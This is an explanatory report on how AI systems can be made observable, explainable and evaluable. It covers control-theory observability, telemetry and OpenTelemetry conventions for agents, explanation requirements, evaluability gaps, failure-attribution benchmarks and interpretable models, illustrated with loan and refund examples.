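# Observability, explainability and evaluability of AI systems, and what they contribute to trustworthiness

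## What do observability, explainability and evaluability mean?

Observability, explainability and evaluability are properties that engineers can build into an AI system so that people can find out how it behaves and decide how much to rely on it. Observability began as a concept in control engineering around 1960. Explainability has long concerned AI researchers, and specialists in software requirements took it up in 2019. Assessors of foreign-aid projects used the term evaluability before anyone applied it to AI.

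In a hypothetical case, a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a woman who would have repaid it, and she complains. The bank has to establish which data about her reached the system, which version of the model scored them, what the score was, and whether a clerk or an automatic rule acted on it. She wants to know why the system refused her, in terms she can check and perhaps act on. The bank's risk managers, and possibly a regulator, want to know how often the system refuses people who would have repaid, and whether it will continue to do so.

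Observability is the degree to which someone can work out what happened inside a system from the signals it emits and the records it leaves. Explainability is the degree to which a system can give a particular person a true and usable account of why it behaved as it did. Evaluability is the degree to which a system can produce, and keep current, enough evidence for decisions about its use. Evaluability concerns how often something happens and whether it will happen again. A system can have a lot of one of these properties and very little of another.

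Explanation and evaluation both need records. If the bank kept no copy of the data that the model scored, nobody can accurately explain the refusal to the applicant or count similar refusals. Srivastava and Sah (2026) write in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that without observability, "no evidence exists". But records alone aren't enough. A complete log of the refusal may run to thousands of lines that the applicant can't understand. A true explanation of her case (the system read her annual income as a monthly one, say) doesn't show how many other people the same fault affected, and she can't tell from a 4% error rate what to correct. Explanation and evaluation also help each other. An explanation gives the risk managers a specific fault to search for, and someone has to test whether the system's explanations are true.

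### Kálmán's definition of observability

Observability has the strictest definition of the three. Rudolf Kálmán, a Hungarian-American engineer, introduced it for linear dynamic systems, meaning systems whose next state is a fixed linear function of the present one. In its simplest form, with no outside input, such a system is a pair of equations:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the internal state at time t, and the matrix A turns it into the next state. The sensor readings are y(t), and the matrix C determines which parts of the state the sensors pick up. An observer knows A and C and sees the readings, but not x. The system is observable if the observer can always work out the starting state x(0) from the readings. The observer can then use A to compute every later state.

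A simple test shows whether the system is observable. The reading at time 0 is Cx(0), the next is CAx(0), the one after that CA²x(0), and so on. Stacking the matrices C, CA, and so on down to CAⁿ⁻¹ gives the observability matrix. The first n readings give linear equations for x(0), which have exactly one solution if and only if this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its rows are linearly independent. Later readings add no information because, by the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower ones.

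For example, the state of a cart on a straight track is its position and speed, so n = 2. At each step, its position increases by its speed, and its speed stays the same, which gives A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], written row by row.

Suppose the designers fit a position sensor, so that C = [1, 0]. Then CA = [1, 1], the observability matrix is [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and its rank is 2, so the system is observable. If the sensor reads 3 metres and then 5 metres, the observer can infer that the cart started at 3 metres and moves at 2 metres per step, without measuring the speed directly.

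Suppose they fit a speed sensor instead, so that C = [0, 1]. Then CA = [0, 1] as well, the matrix is [[0, 1], [0, 1]], and its rank is only 1. The readings stay at 2, 2, 2, ... whether the cart started at 3 metres or 3 kilometres, so no later analysis can recover its position from them.

It is the same cart both times. Only C has changed, and C is the designers' choice of what to measure.

The missing position matters for some purposes, but not for enforcing a speed limit. Control theorists have a weaker notion of observability, called functional observability, which requires only that the readings determine the particular combination of state variables someone needs, not the whole state. Similarly, a bank needs the quantities that bear on a refusal, but can ignore most of the others.

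The calculation also used A, because position readings reveal the speed only to someone who knows how the cart moves. The people who run a large neural network can in principle store every intermediate number and still have little idea what those numbers mean. Being able to measure everything in a system therefore doesn't guarantee understanding it, which is one reason to distinguish explainability from observability.

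### The looser meaning in software

Software engineers borrowed the term "observability" from control theory and applied it to programs that run across many machines. Nobody can write down the matrix A for such a program, so they dropped the rank test and kept the general idea. In software, observability is the practical ability to work out what a program is doing, or was doing, from its telemetry, the data it sends out as it runs.

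Telemetry usually comes as metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number at a point in time, such as requests per second. A log is a series of time-stamped entries. A trace is the record of one task from start to end, and a span is one timed step in it. For the refused loan, the trace might hold separate spans for fetching the credit file, running the model, applying the bank's cut-off score and sending the letter. Each span has an identifier that links it to the step that called it. An engineer can then see, for instance, that the credit file arrived late and the model scored an empty field.

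Vendors of monitoring products define observability in several ways, some as a property of the system and some as the tools they sell. A demanding definition requires that engineers can understand any state the program gets into, however unusual, without releasing new code. In monitoring, by contrast, a team watches signals it chose in advance. In practice, many people use the two terms interchangeably, and part of the change in terminology was rebranding. Still, the requirement about new code fits Kálmán's lesson fairly well. Developers decide before release what the program will record, so if it didn't record the model version in March, engineers can't recover that version from the logs in June.

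When a conventional service fails, slow responses or error codes often reveal it, but an AI model can answer on time, raise no error and still be wrong. Teams therefore add signals such as output quality and drift, a gradual change in the incoming data or in the model's performance. Unlike ordinary telemetry, output quality can't be read from a sensor. A person or another program has to judge each answer, so this part of observability depends on evaluation.

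### Explainability as a requirement

Observability, explainability or evaluability is a designed property if developers set it as a requirement before they build the system, together with a test for whether the finished system meets it. "The system shall be explainable" is not a usable requirement because nobody can say what would count as breaking it.

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste et al., 2026) calls a requirement verifiable if objective criteria or tests exist to decide whether a system satisfies it. One requirement in the study, written by a drafting tool based on a language model, fails this standard. The tool wrote that a mathematics app should offer explanations to make its interface easier to understand, perhaps through tooltips or clearer error messages. It left out which parts of the interface were hard, when the explanations should appear, and how anyone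 could check the result. A bank could set more specific requirements for the loan system. Every refusal letter must name the factors that counted most against the applicant. In a trial, at least eight in ten applicants must be able to work out from the letter what would have to change. When testers make that change and run the model again, the decision must change too. The trial would show whether applicants understand the letter, and rerunning the model would show whether the letter describes it accurately.

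Requirements engineers distinguish functional requirements, which specify what a system does (compute a credit score), from non-functional ones, which specify how well or under what constraints it does it (speed, security, ease of use). In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (2019), Köhl, Baum and colleagues placed explainability in the non-functional group. They were responding to demands for explainable systems that didn't make clear what "explainable" meant. Their template for a requirement has slots for the system, the target group, the context, the thing to explain (the explanandum) and the aspect of it that matters. For the bank, the requirement would be that the loan system must be explainable to refused applicants, when they receive the decision, in terms of the factors behind the refusal. The paper itself worked through a hypothetical hiring case, and its authors hoped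 for an eventual certification process.

The template is useful mostly because it stops us from calling a system "explainable" without saying to whom and about what. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) makes the same point with a car's navigation system that directs the driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The system's message log records the accident and may well explain the detour to an engineer, but it is too low-level and verbose for an ordinary driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident carries the same information and might be enough to explain the detour to the driver.

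Bohlender and Köhl add two conditions. An explanation has to contain real information about the thing it explains, which separates a faithful explanation from a made-up story. It also has to produce understanding, not just the feeling of having understood. They are cautious about measuring understanding by results, because an engineer who is given a ready-made fix can repair a bug without understanding it.

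Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, asked users whether they wanted explanations. Their online survey of 107 people described a navigation system that suggests an unfamiliar route. Of the 20 respondents who used a built-in car system, 19 were interested or extremely interested in an explanation, as were 72 of the 107 asked about a smartphone version. About two thirds of respondents wanted explanations only on request. Many also expected explanations to do harm, and the largest group of complaints, 27%, was about unnecessary information. Chazette and Schneider call explainability a double-edged sword because it can make software easier or harder to use, depending on its design. The sample was small, came from Brazil and Germany and was at ease with computers, and the questions concerned everyday apps, so the percentages are weak evidence of what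 people would want when applying for a loan. The paper's practical advice applies more widely. Developers should consider non-functional requirements from the start because they are hard to fix late in a project.

*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (Chazette, Klünder and colleagues, 2022) identifies six activities for developing explainable systems, based on a review of 79 papers and interviews with 19 practitioners. A team defines its vision for explainability, analyses the stakeholders, analyses the back end, weighs trade-offs with other qualities, designs the explanations and evaluates them. The practitioners planned a process for an imaginary self-driving car. Their agreement suggests that the activities fit into ordinary development work, but doesn't show whether they lead to better explanations.

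*Towards explainability as a functional requirement* (Habiba, Bogner and Wagner, 2024) instead classes explainability as an essential functional requirement. Much of the disagreement comes from describing requirements at different levels. "Refused applicants can understand the decision" describes a quality of the whole system, whereas "the letter names the main factors" describes a function that a programmer can write. A project that takes explainability seriously will probably have both kinds of requirement.

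The definition of explainability is still changing. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four definitions and finds none that applies universally. Köhl and colleagues require an explanation to make a representative member of the target group understand. A later definition requires only that it contribute to understanding, and Leue and colleagues agree. They also require that the information be provably correct and that its contribution to understanding be measurable. Provable correctness is realistic for a system that engineers built from explicit models, such as their example of a smart coffee machine. It looks much harder for a model that learned its behaviour from data, because there is no explicit model from which to prove it. The definition used in this report requires the information to be correct, but not provably correct.

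### Evaluability, from aid projects to AI

Aid agencies have long defined evaluability as the extent to which someone can evaluate a project "in a reliable and credible fashion". The definition comes from the OECD's Development Assistance Committee, and *Planning evaluability assessments*, from Britain's former aid ministry, DFID, also adopts it. For example, an evaluator who arrives at the end of a school-building programme can't measure its effect on attendance if nobody counted the pupils beforehand. Vaessen, in *Evaluability and why it is Important for Evaluators and Non-Evaluators*, therefore recommends evaluability assessments at the design stage of a project as well as during implementation.

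Srivastava and Sah apply the idea to decisions about AI. Let D be a decision, such as putting a model into service, and E the available evidence. They write Conf(D | E) for the confidence, between 0 and 1, that the evidence warrants the decision, and τ(D) for the required threshold, which is higher when mistakes are more serious. An organisation should go ahead only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D). They call a shortfall in confidence an evaluability gap.

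Srivastava and Sah give the example of two hospitals that use the same diagnostic model, with the same measured accuracy of 94%. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with the earlier standard of care, and it records every case in which a clinician overrides the model. The other let clinicians use the model as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. On their account, the first hospital can defend its decision to deploy and the second can't, although the model performs identically in both. The framework is less precise than its notation suggests. It lists six properties of good evidence, including observability, but leaves open how to combine them and doesn't prescribe a single way to calculate the confidence, so it is best read as a statement of what an evaluable system is for.

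The loan case shows why evaluation has to be planned before launch. When the bank refuses an applicant, it never learns whether she would have repaid, so its repayment records cover only the people it approved. Two systems could have the same repayment rate among approved borrowers even if one turns away far more applicants who would have repaid, and perfect logs of every refusal would not show which one does. One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse and track whether they repay. The bank will lose money on some of these loans, and it has to run the test while the system is in use because it can't collect the evidence afterwards.

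### Transparency, opacity, agents and trust

Transparency here means that the people concerned can find out what they need to know about a system. Observability, explainability and evaluability all serve this general aim. Other authors use the word more narrowly. Chazette and Schneider adopt an informal definition of transparency as the opposite of opacity, meaning that people can see a system's inner mechanism. In the wider sense, a bank can improve transparency considerably by publishing its model's error rates, even if nobody can see how the model works inside.

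A system is opaque to a person when that person cannot know or understand a relevant part of how it works. The same loan model may be opaque to an applicant because the bank keeps it secret, and to the bank's engineers because it is too complex to follow. These two kinds of opacity have different remedies.

"Interpretability" has no settled definition. Chazette and Schneider define it as the degree to which a user understands and can use the explanations given, so it depends partly on the user. Leue and colleagues define it as the system's ability to provide meaning in understandable terms. "Explainability" already covers what the system provides, so the choice between these definitions matters little in this report.

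An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little supervision. (Bohlender and Köhl instead use "agent" for whoever receives an explanation.) A loan agent might request documents, query a credit bureau, write to the applicant and then decide. Finding out what happened then means tracing a chain of actions, each of which may have changed what the agent saw next.

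Trust is an attitude that includes a person's willingness to rely on something, though theories differ over what else it involves. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and those who run it, and means that they deserve to be relied on for a stated purpose. Writers on requirements often conflate the two. Leue and colleagues, for instance, list trust among a system's non-functional requirements, though trust is the user's attitude, and a persuasive but false explanation can raise it. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021) observe in *Explainability Auditing for Intelligent Systems* that guidelines for trustworthy AI treat explainability as a central facet of a trustworthy system. That is a reasonable aim, but a loan system could record everything, explain each refusal truthfully, supply excellent evidence about itself, and still reject too many good applicants. The evidence would then count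 against relying on it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is, so in this case it would fall.

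## What must a system record so that its behaviour can be reconstructed?

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can often reproduce the failure by running it again with the same input. This is much less reliable for agents built on language models. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) points out that such agents behave in a range of ways given the same input, so a second run may succeed where the first failed. An investigator therefore depends on what the system recorded during the first run.

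*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) argues that robots and autonomous systems should carry an equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor readings and the relevant parts of the machine's internal state, so that investigators could work out what the robot did and why after an accident. Aircraft designers know in advance that altitude and airspeed will matter, but an AI agent reads documents, calls tools and changes records in other systems, so its developers first have to decide what to record.

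### What metrics, logs and traces preserve

A metric takes little space because it reduces many events to one number. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. If the average refund falls from £61 to £54 in a week, a metric will show the fall, but not which customers received too little. Logs keep the individual events, but on a busy system entries from hundreds of customers are interleaved, and a plain log may have nothing that links one customer's entries. In a trace, all the spans carry the same trace identifier, so software can link them and rebuild the whole task as a tree.

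AI changes what logs, metrics and traces contain. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes logs that hold prompts, safety-filter events and the model's raw output, where they once held mostly error messages. Metrics now cover drift and the cost of running the model, as well as processor use. Traces connect the model's reasoning steps, its requests to other software and its memory lookups.

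*AI Agent Observability*, a guide from Sentry, which sells monitoring software, gives an example of what conventional monitoring misses. The monitor shows that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds. In that time the agent called the model five times, the third call picked the wrong tool, the tool returned outdated information, and the model summarised that information accurately.

### What an AI system has to record beyond ordinary telemetry

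Developers often request a model by a general name, and the provider decides which version to run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a specification of common names for telemetry fields, therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded, with "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as example values. If the provider puts a newer version behind the same name, an agent may behave differently even though its developers haven't changed its code. The provider's identity can also be uncertain, because several hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format. Software that infers the provider from the format may record the wrong company.

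The system should also record its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the maximum length of the answer. Some services accept a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry's description, using the same seed only makes the same result more likely.

The largest item to record is the full context, meaning everything the model received: its standing instructions, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the descriptions of the tools it could use. The user's last message is a small part of this. Software that runs agents may shorten or summarise old messages to fit a model's length limit, so the record has to contain the text the model received, not only the stored conversation.

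For each tool call, the system must record the tool's name, the inputs and the result. Without the inputs, a reader would know that the agent called the refund tool but not what sum it entered. The result is needed because the model acts on what the tool returned at that moment, and the same database query may return something else a week later.

Many agents also keep a memory of notes that they write in one session and read in another. A wrong note can do damage weeks later. To trace the damage back to a note, an investigator needs a record of each note's content, the run that wrote it and every later run that read it.

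Finally, the record must include what people did. If a clerk changes a refund from £120 to £90 and the system stores only the final sum, the clerk's decision looks like the agent's. Cloudflare's *Tracing*, the documentation for an agent platform, treats approvals as separate spans, alongside model calls and tool runs. The span for an override should ideally also include what the clerk saw before deciding, since a clerk who approved a refund without seeing the policy can hardly have checked the refund against it.

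### The OpenTelemetry conventions

If a company stores all this in its own format, every tool that reads the records needs a converter. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains common formats for telemetry, has conventions for generative AI that are meant to spare developers this work. They define a span for each kind of operation, such as chatting with a model, retrieving data, running a tool or invoking an agent, and specify which fields the span should carry.

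Few of these fields are mandatory. A span for a model call must name the operation and the provider, and also the requested model if available. The conventions only recommend recording the model that responded, the temperature and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Messages and the arguments and results of tool calls are not recorded by default, because OpenTelemetry considers such content sensitive and often large. A shop can therefore follow the conventions fully and still have no record of what its agent read.

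Developers who want to record the content can write it onto the spans, which suits test environments and places where the storage complies with privacy rules. They can also put it in a separate store and leave only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends a separate store for live systems with a lot of telemetry or with sensitive data, partly because the company can then let its engineers see the timings without letting them read customers' messages.

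In April 2026, the list of operations also had no entry for reading or writing an agent's memory, though it had one for retrieval. Developers could still record memory reads and writes as tool calls or database queries, but anyone reading the trace would have to know which database held the memory.

The conventions still have the official status "Development", which means that names can change, and they often have. Greptime (2026), a summary on a vendor's blog, lists GenAI changes in each version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to their own repository so that they could develop at their own pace. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there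 as of 21 August.

In a practitioner's post from 8 October, *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, Fngi (2026) still gives the status of the OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions as Development and explains why this matters in daily work. If an update renames a field that a dashboard uses to select data, some of the data disappears from the dashboard without an error message. A team might then conclude that failures had become rarer when it had only stopped counting some of them. Fngi advises treating field names as a versioned contract, converting old names to new ones on export, and checking regularly that the dashboard covers the expected share of the data.

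Vendors are adopting OpenTelemetry in the meantime. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic launched a public beta of trace export in this format in October 2026. But adoption doesn't guarantee uniform records. For instance, Sentry's guide presents `gen_ai.request` as the standard label for any model call, whereas OpenTelemetry's list has `chat` and `generate_content`. Each framework for building agents also needs its own connection to the standard. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that each connection takes substantial engineering time, and describes a trial in which a team of AI agents writes the connections and engineers review them.

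The changing names reflect a disagreement about what the basic unit of observation should be. Steinder and Franke count dozens of agent frameworks and protocols and find no consensus on the core concepts. Cloudflare makes one trace for each turn, meaning one request to an agent and its response. If the agent writes a wrong note in one turn and acts on it in the next, the cause and the effect are in different traces, and only the conversation identifier connects them. Systems with several agents have a similar problem. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) describe an IBM system in which each agent writes its own log, so an engineer following one request has to join the logs of all the agents it reached. They note that passing the trace identifier with each message between agents would let the engineer follow the request directly.

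### AgentTrace's three kinds of record

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes sorting an agent's records by source. Operational records come from the agent's own code and show which method ran, with which arguments, for how long, and whether it failed. Cognitive records cover the exchange with the language model, including prompts, answers and any reasoning text the model returns. Contextual records cover traffic with the outside world, such as web requests, database queries and file access.

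All three kinds of record use a common format that includes a unique identifier, the kind of record, the time, and the trace and span identifiers. An engineer can use the shared identifiers to link a line of reasoning to the database query that followed it.

AgentTrace collects most of this without changes to the agent's code. When the agent starts, the tool wraps each of its public methods in a second function. This wrapper writes a start record, runs the original method, and then writes a completion record with the duration and a summary of the result. If the method fails, the wrapper records the error and passes it on, so the agent behaves as it would without the wrapper. When a model's answer contains a marked reasoning section, the wrapper extracts it and stores it as a cognitive record. Similar patches to common software libraries capture the outside traffic.

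Two design choices limit what an investigator can recover. The wrappers store only summaries of arguments and results, which may omit details the investigator needs. The agent also keeps running when logging fails, so the service stays available but some actions may go unrecorded. That seems the right priority for a shop assistant, but a company might prefer a system that moves large sums to halt. The paper requires every record to be faithful to the agent's internal behaviour, but a logger can guarantee only that it copied the reasoning text correctly, not that the text reflects what determined the answer. AlSayyad and colleagues also claim low overhead but report no measurements of it.

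### A wrong refund in five spans

The refund agent can show how much each level of detail adds. In this invented case, a customer returns £120 headphones 20 days after delivery. The shop's current policy gives a full refund within 30 days. An older version, which deducted 25% after 14 days, is still among the documents the agent searches. The agent pays £90.

| Step | Span | Without content | With full context |
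|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Model requested and served, 1.1 s, no error | The customer asks for a refund; the model asks for the returns policy |
| 2 | Retrieval | Search of the policy store, 0.2 s, no error | The text of the old policy, with the 25% deduction |
| 3 | Tool call: look up order | 0.1 s, no error | Price £120, delivered 20 days ago |
| 4 | Model call | Same model, 1.4 s, no error | The model applies the deduction and arrives at £90 |
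| 5 | Tool call: pay refund | 0.3 s, no error | The agent enters £90 and the payment service accepts it |

Someone who has only the final output, a message that £90 is on its way, can see that the sum is wrong under the current policy but not why. The agent may have misread the price, miscalculated, skipped the policy or found the wrong one, or a clerk may have changed the sum. As with the cart that had only a speed sensor, several different histories could produce the same output.

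The spans without content rule out some of these explanations. They show that the agent searched the policy store, looked up the order before it paid, and paid once, and that the same model version handled both model calls. If the system records approvals and overrides as spans, their absence also rules out intervention by the clerk. But every step finished without an error, and nothing in the spans distinguishes step 2 from a correct retrieval.

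The full context makes it easy to see that the first error in the trace is the document from step 2, three steps before the payment. The order data at step 3 are correct, the calculation at step 4 is correct for the policy the model was given, and step 5 pays the sum from step 4. An investigator who started from the payment and looked for the nearest mistake would probably blame the model's arithmetic.

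A partial record may not show which version of the shop's returns policy the agent read. When developers turn on the recording of retrieved documents, OpenTelemetry's format specifies at least an identifier and a relevance score for each one. If staff edit the policy but keep its identifier, the trace will show only that the agent read "returns-policy". To identify the version, the shop needs to record the text itself, a version number or a hash, which is a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does.

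Even the complete trace doesn't show why the old policy was still in the document store. The investigator needs records from outside the agent for that, such as the document store's history. None of these records would have stopped the payment. Naik and colleagues distinguish observability, which describes what happens, from governance, which sets and enforces rules. To prevent the payment, the shop would have needed a rule that blocks expired policies from retrieval.

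### How well can anyone find the faulty step?

Real traces can run to hundreds of steps, and researchers have tested whether language models can read them in place of people. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset built from the failure logs of 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would have turned the failure into a success. In the refund case, this is step 2.

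The researchers then gave language models the whole log at once, one step at a time, or in halves, where the model was repeatedly asked to choose the half containing the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Models were better at finding the agent when they read the whole log, and better at finding the step when they went through the log step by step.

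TRAIL (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) set a harder task, in which a model had to find and classify each error in a trace. The 148 traces came from agents that looked up information or repaired software, and annotators marked 841 errors in them. The best-performing model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Some traces were too long for some of the models to read.

Later methods improved on the first results. West, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, had a model infer the hidden cause of an action, propose a minimal correction, and predict how the run would then have continued. On the Who&When logs from automatically generated agent teams, this raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 16.67% to 47.46%. On logs from a hand-built system, where the runs are more complex, accuracy rose from 12.07% to 29.31%. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model on failures whose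 causes were known because the team had either planted the fault or located it by replaying runs with corrections. The model beat much larger commercial ones on Who&When by up to 18%.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do considerably better. Human annotators supplied the answer keys, and the Who&When experts had to settle uncertain cases by discussion, so neither dataset measures how often people are right. But the results are low enough that a company should check a model's conclusion about a trace before accepting it.

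The definition of a decisive step suggests a test. The shop could restore the agent's state just after step 2, substitute the current policy and rerun the remaining steps. Because the agent's behaviour varies, one rerun isn't enough, but if ten reruns with the current policy all end at £120 and ten with the old policy all end at £90, the diagnosis is fairly secure. The reruns must use a dummy payment tool so that they don't issue real refunds. The shop can only run this test if the system recorded the agent's full context at that point.

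### Signals computed from traces

No one can read every trace, so teams also compute summary numbers that indicate where to look. Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes several based on entropy, a measure from information theory of how spread out a set of choices is. If an agent uses tool i in a share pᵢ of its calls, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

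Suppose the refund agent makes ten tool calls: eight to the policy search, one to the order database and one to the payment service. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The policy search contributes 0.8 × 0.32 ≈ 0.26 bits and the other two tools contribute 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.33 bits each, for a total of about 0.92 bits. An even split among the three tools would give the maximum, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Using only one tool would give 0.

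The same formula applied to whole sequences of steps gives trajectory entropy, which is 0 if an agent follows the same path every time it does a task. Arigbabu also defines information gain as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before it gathers evidence minus their entropy afterwards. Calculating it requires the agent to state probabilities for the possible answers, which many agents don't do.

A figure of 0.92 bits doesn't identify which tool dominated. Eight payments, one policy search and one order lookup would give the same number, and the shop would want to know about that at once. The figure also omits the order of the calls, their arguments and whether the results were right, so the refund agent would score the same with the old policy as with the new one. A change in the number is more useful than its level. If an agent that normally searches once starts to search eight times, someone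 should open the traces.

Arigbabu calls the signals descriptive, and his own studies support this description. The first used 72 synthetic runs from four types of agent. The type with the most varied paths, at 1.89 bits, succeeded in 61% of its runs, while one with slightly less varied paths, at 1.80 bits, succeeded in 78%. The second study shows how heavily such numbers depend on how the runs are recorded. It ran a planning assistant on two frameworks, with three tasks on each, and every entropy value was the same for both because he had converted all the runs into the same five-step template. The action entropy of 2.32 bits is log₂ 5, the value for any run with five different steps. One framework's cost also appeared as zero because the data needed to estimate it were missing.

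### Storage, sampling and privacy

Storing the full context of every model call takes a lot of space, because each call usually includes everything that came before. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 50 steps produces 50,000 tokens of new text. But the model receives 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 1,275,000. A system that stores each call in full therefore keeps about 25 times as much text as it needs. It can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece of text once and giving each span a list of references to the pieces it used.

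The usual remedy for high volume is sampling, which means keeping only some of the traces. The simplest method decides at random, when a task starts, whether to keep its trace. Suppose the shop keeps 1% of traces and the old policy causes 50 wrong refunds in a week. The chance that it has kept a trace of at least one of those refunds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the chance that it has the trace for a particular customer who complains is 1%. A 1% sample is adequate for estimating average response times, but not for investigating individual complaints.

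Other systems wait until the task ends and then keep the traces that look unusual, typically those with errors or long delays. The refund trace had neither, so this rule would discard it. The shop would do better to keep every trace in which money moves. Similarly, under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the software that saves messages to the separate content store should run whether or not the system keeps the span.

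Retention periods involve the same trade-off. If the shop deletes its traces after 30 days and the customer notices the missing £30 on day 45, the evidence is gone. Long retention costs money and leaves more personal data for someone to steal or misuse. Even so, some AI laws require companies to keep logs for a minimum time. One compromise is to delete most content early but keep records of decisions longer while people can still dispute them.

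Privacy is the harder problem, because the content needed to reconstruct a run is also what customers would least like strangers to read. People tell a refund agent about their health, money and families, often without being asked. Cloudflare advises recording only what is safe to store, but the default settings on its own platform differ. The Think framework leaves out messages and tool data unless the developer asks for them, while the Flue framework stores them unless the developer switches this off. A team that never checked the setting could end up with either no evidence or a large archive of private conversations.

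Redaction removes or replaces sensitive details before storage. As with functional observability, part of the run is enough, but the shop has to decide which facts the reconstruction needs before it deletes the rest. For the refund, these are the price, the delivery date, the policy text and the sum paid. The shop can replace the customer's name and card number with codes and still explain the £90. If an automatic filter also removes dates because they might identify someone, nobody can tell whether the 14-day rule applied. Where the shop itself may be at fault, the customer will also want assurance that nobody has edited the record since, which a tamper-evident log is meant to provide.

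## How are explanations produced, and are they true of the model?

A trace of the refused loan can show which data reached the model and which score came back, but not why those data produced that score, because that calculation happens inside the model. Developers can make the calculation explainable by building a model simple enough for people to read, which then serves as its own explanation. Alternatively, they can train whatever model predicts best and compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. This is a separate, simpler description of the calculation, so it can be wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it matches the computation that produced the behaviour.

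### Models that people can read

MYCIN, a medical program from the early 1970s, diagnosed blood infections with rules its developers wrote by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Today's readable models learn from data, but their developers restrict the form of what they can learn.

A rule list is a short series of conditions checked in order. A bank might use one to refuse anyone with two missed payments in the past year, then refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income, and approve everyone else. The first condition that applies is the whole reason for the decision, and an applicant can check it by hand.

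An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a constant starting value. The developers can plot each curve to see, for instance, how the score changes as income rises from £20,000 to £30,000. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, each of which a reader can still view as a grid.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model of this kind to predict deaths from pneumonia. Its explanation showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Asthma patients in the data had died less often because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. The explanation was true of the model, and reading it let doctors see that the model was unsafe for this use.

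Concept bottleneck models are for inputs such as images or free text, where a single pixel or word means little. One part of the model turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and a second part computes the answer from those scores, often as a weighted sum. A bank could turn an applicant's statements into scores for "irregular income" and "growing debt", then compute a weighted sum of those scores. The training data need labels for the concepts as well as for the outcome.

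The labels can also mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. This fault, known as concept leakage, leaves the label incomplete even though the model's arithmetic is exact.

### Shapley values and a misleading zero

Post-hoc methods require only the ability to run the model, and many work by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. Suppose the bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will default, and the bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above 0.55. Our applicant differs from a typical one in two features, a recently missed payment (A) and a second job (B).

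| Missed payment (A) | Second job (B) | Estimated probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | 0.50 |
| No | Yes | 0.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.60 |

She has both, so her estimate is 0.60 and the bank refuses her. In this model, a second job lowers the estimated risk for people who pay on time and raises it for people who have missed a payment.

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. The best-known way to calculate the shares comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP method on it. The share of feature i is

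φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. Here n is the number of features, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change in the output when feature i is added, over all orders in which the features could be added.

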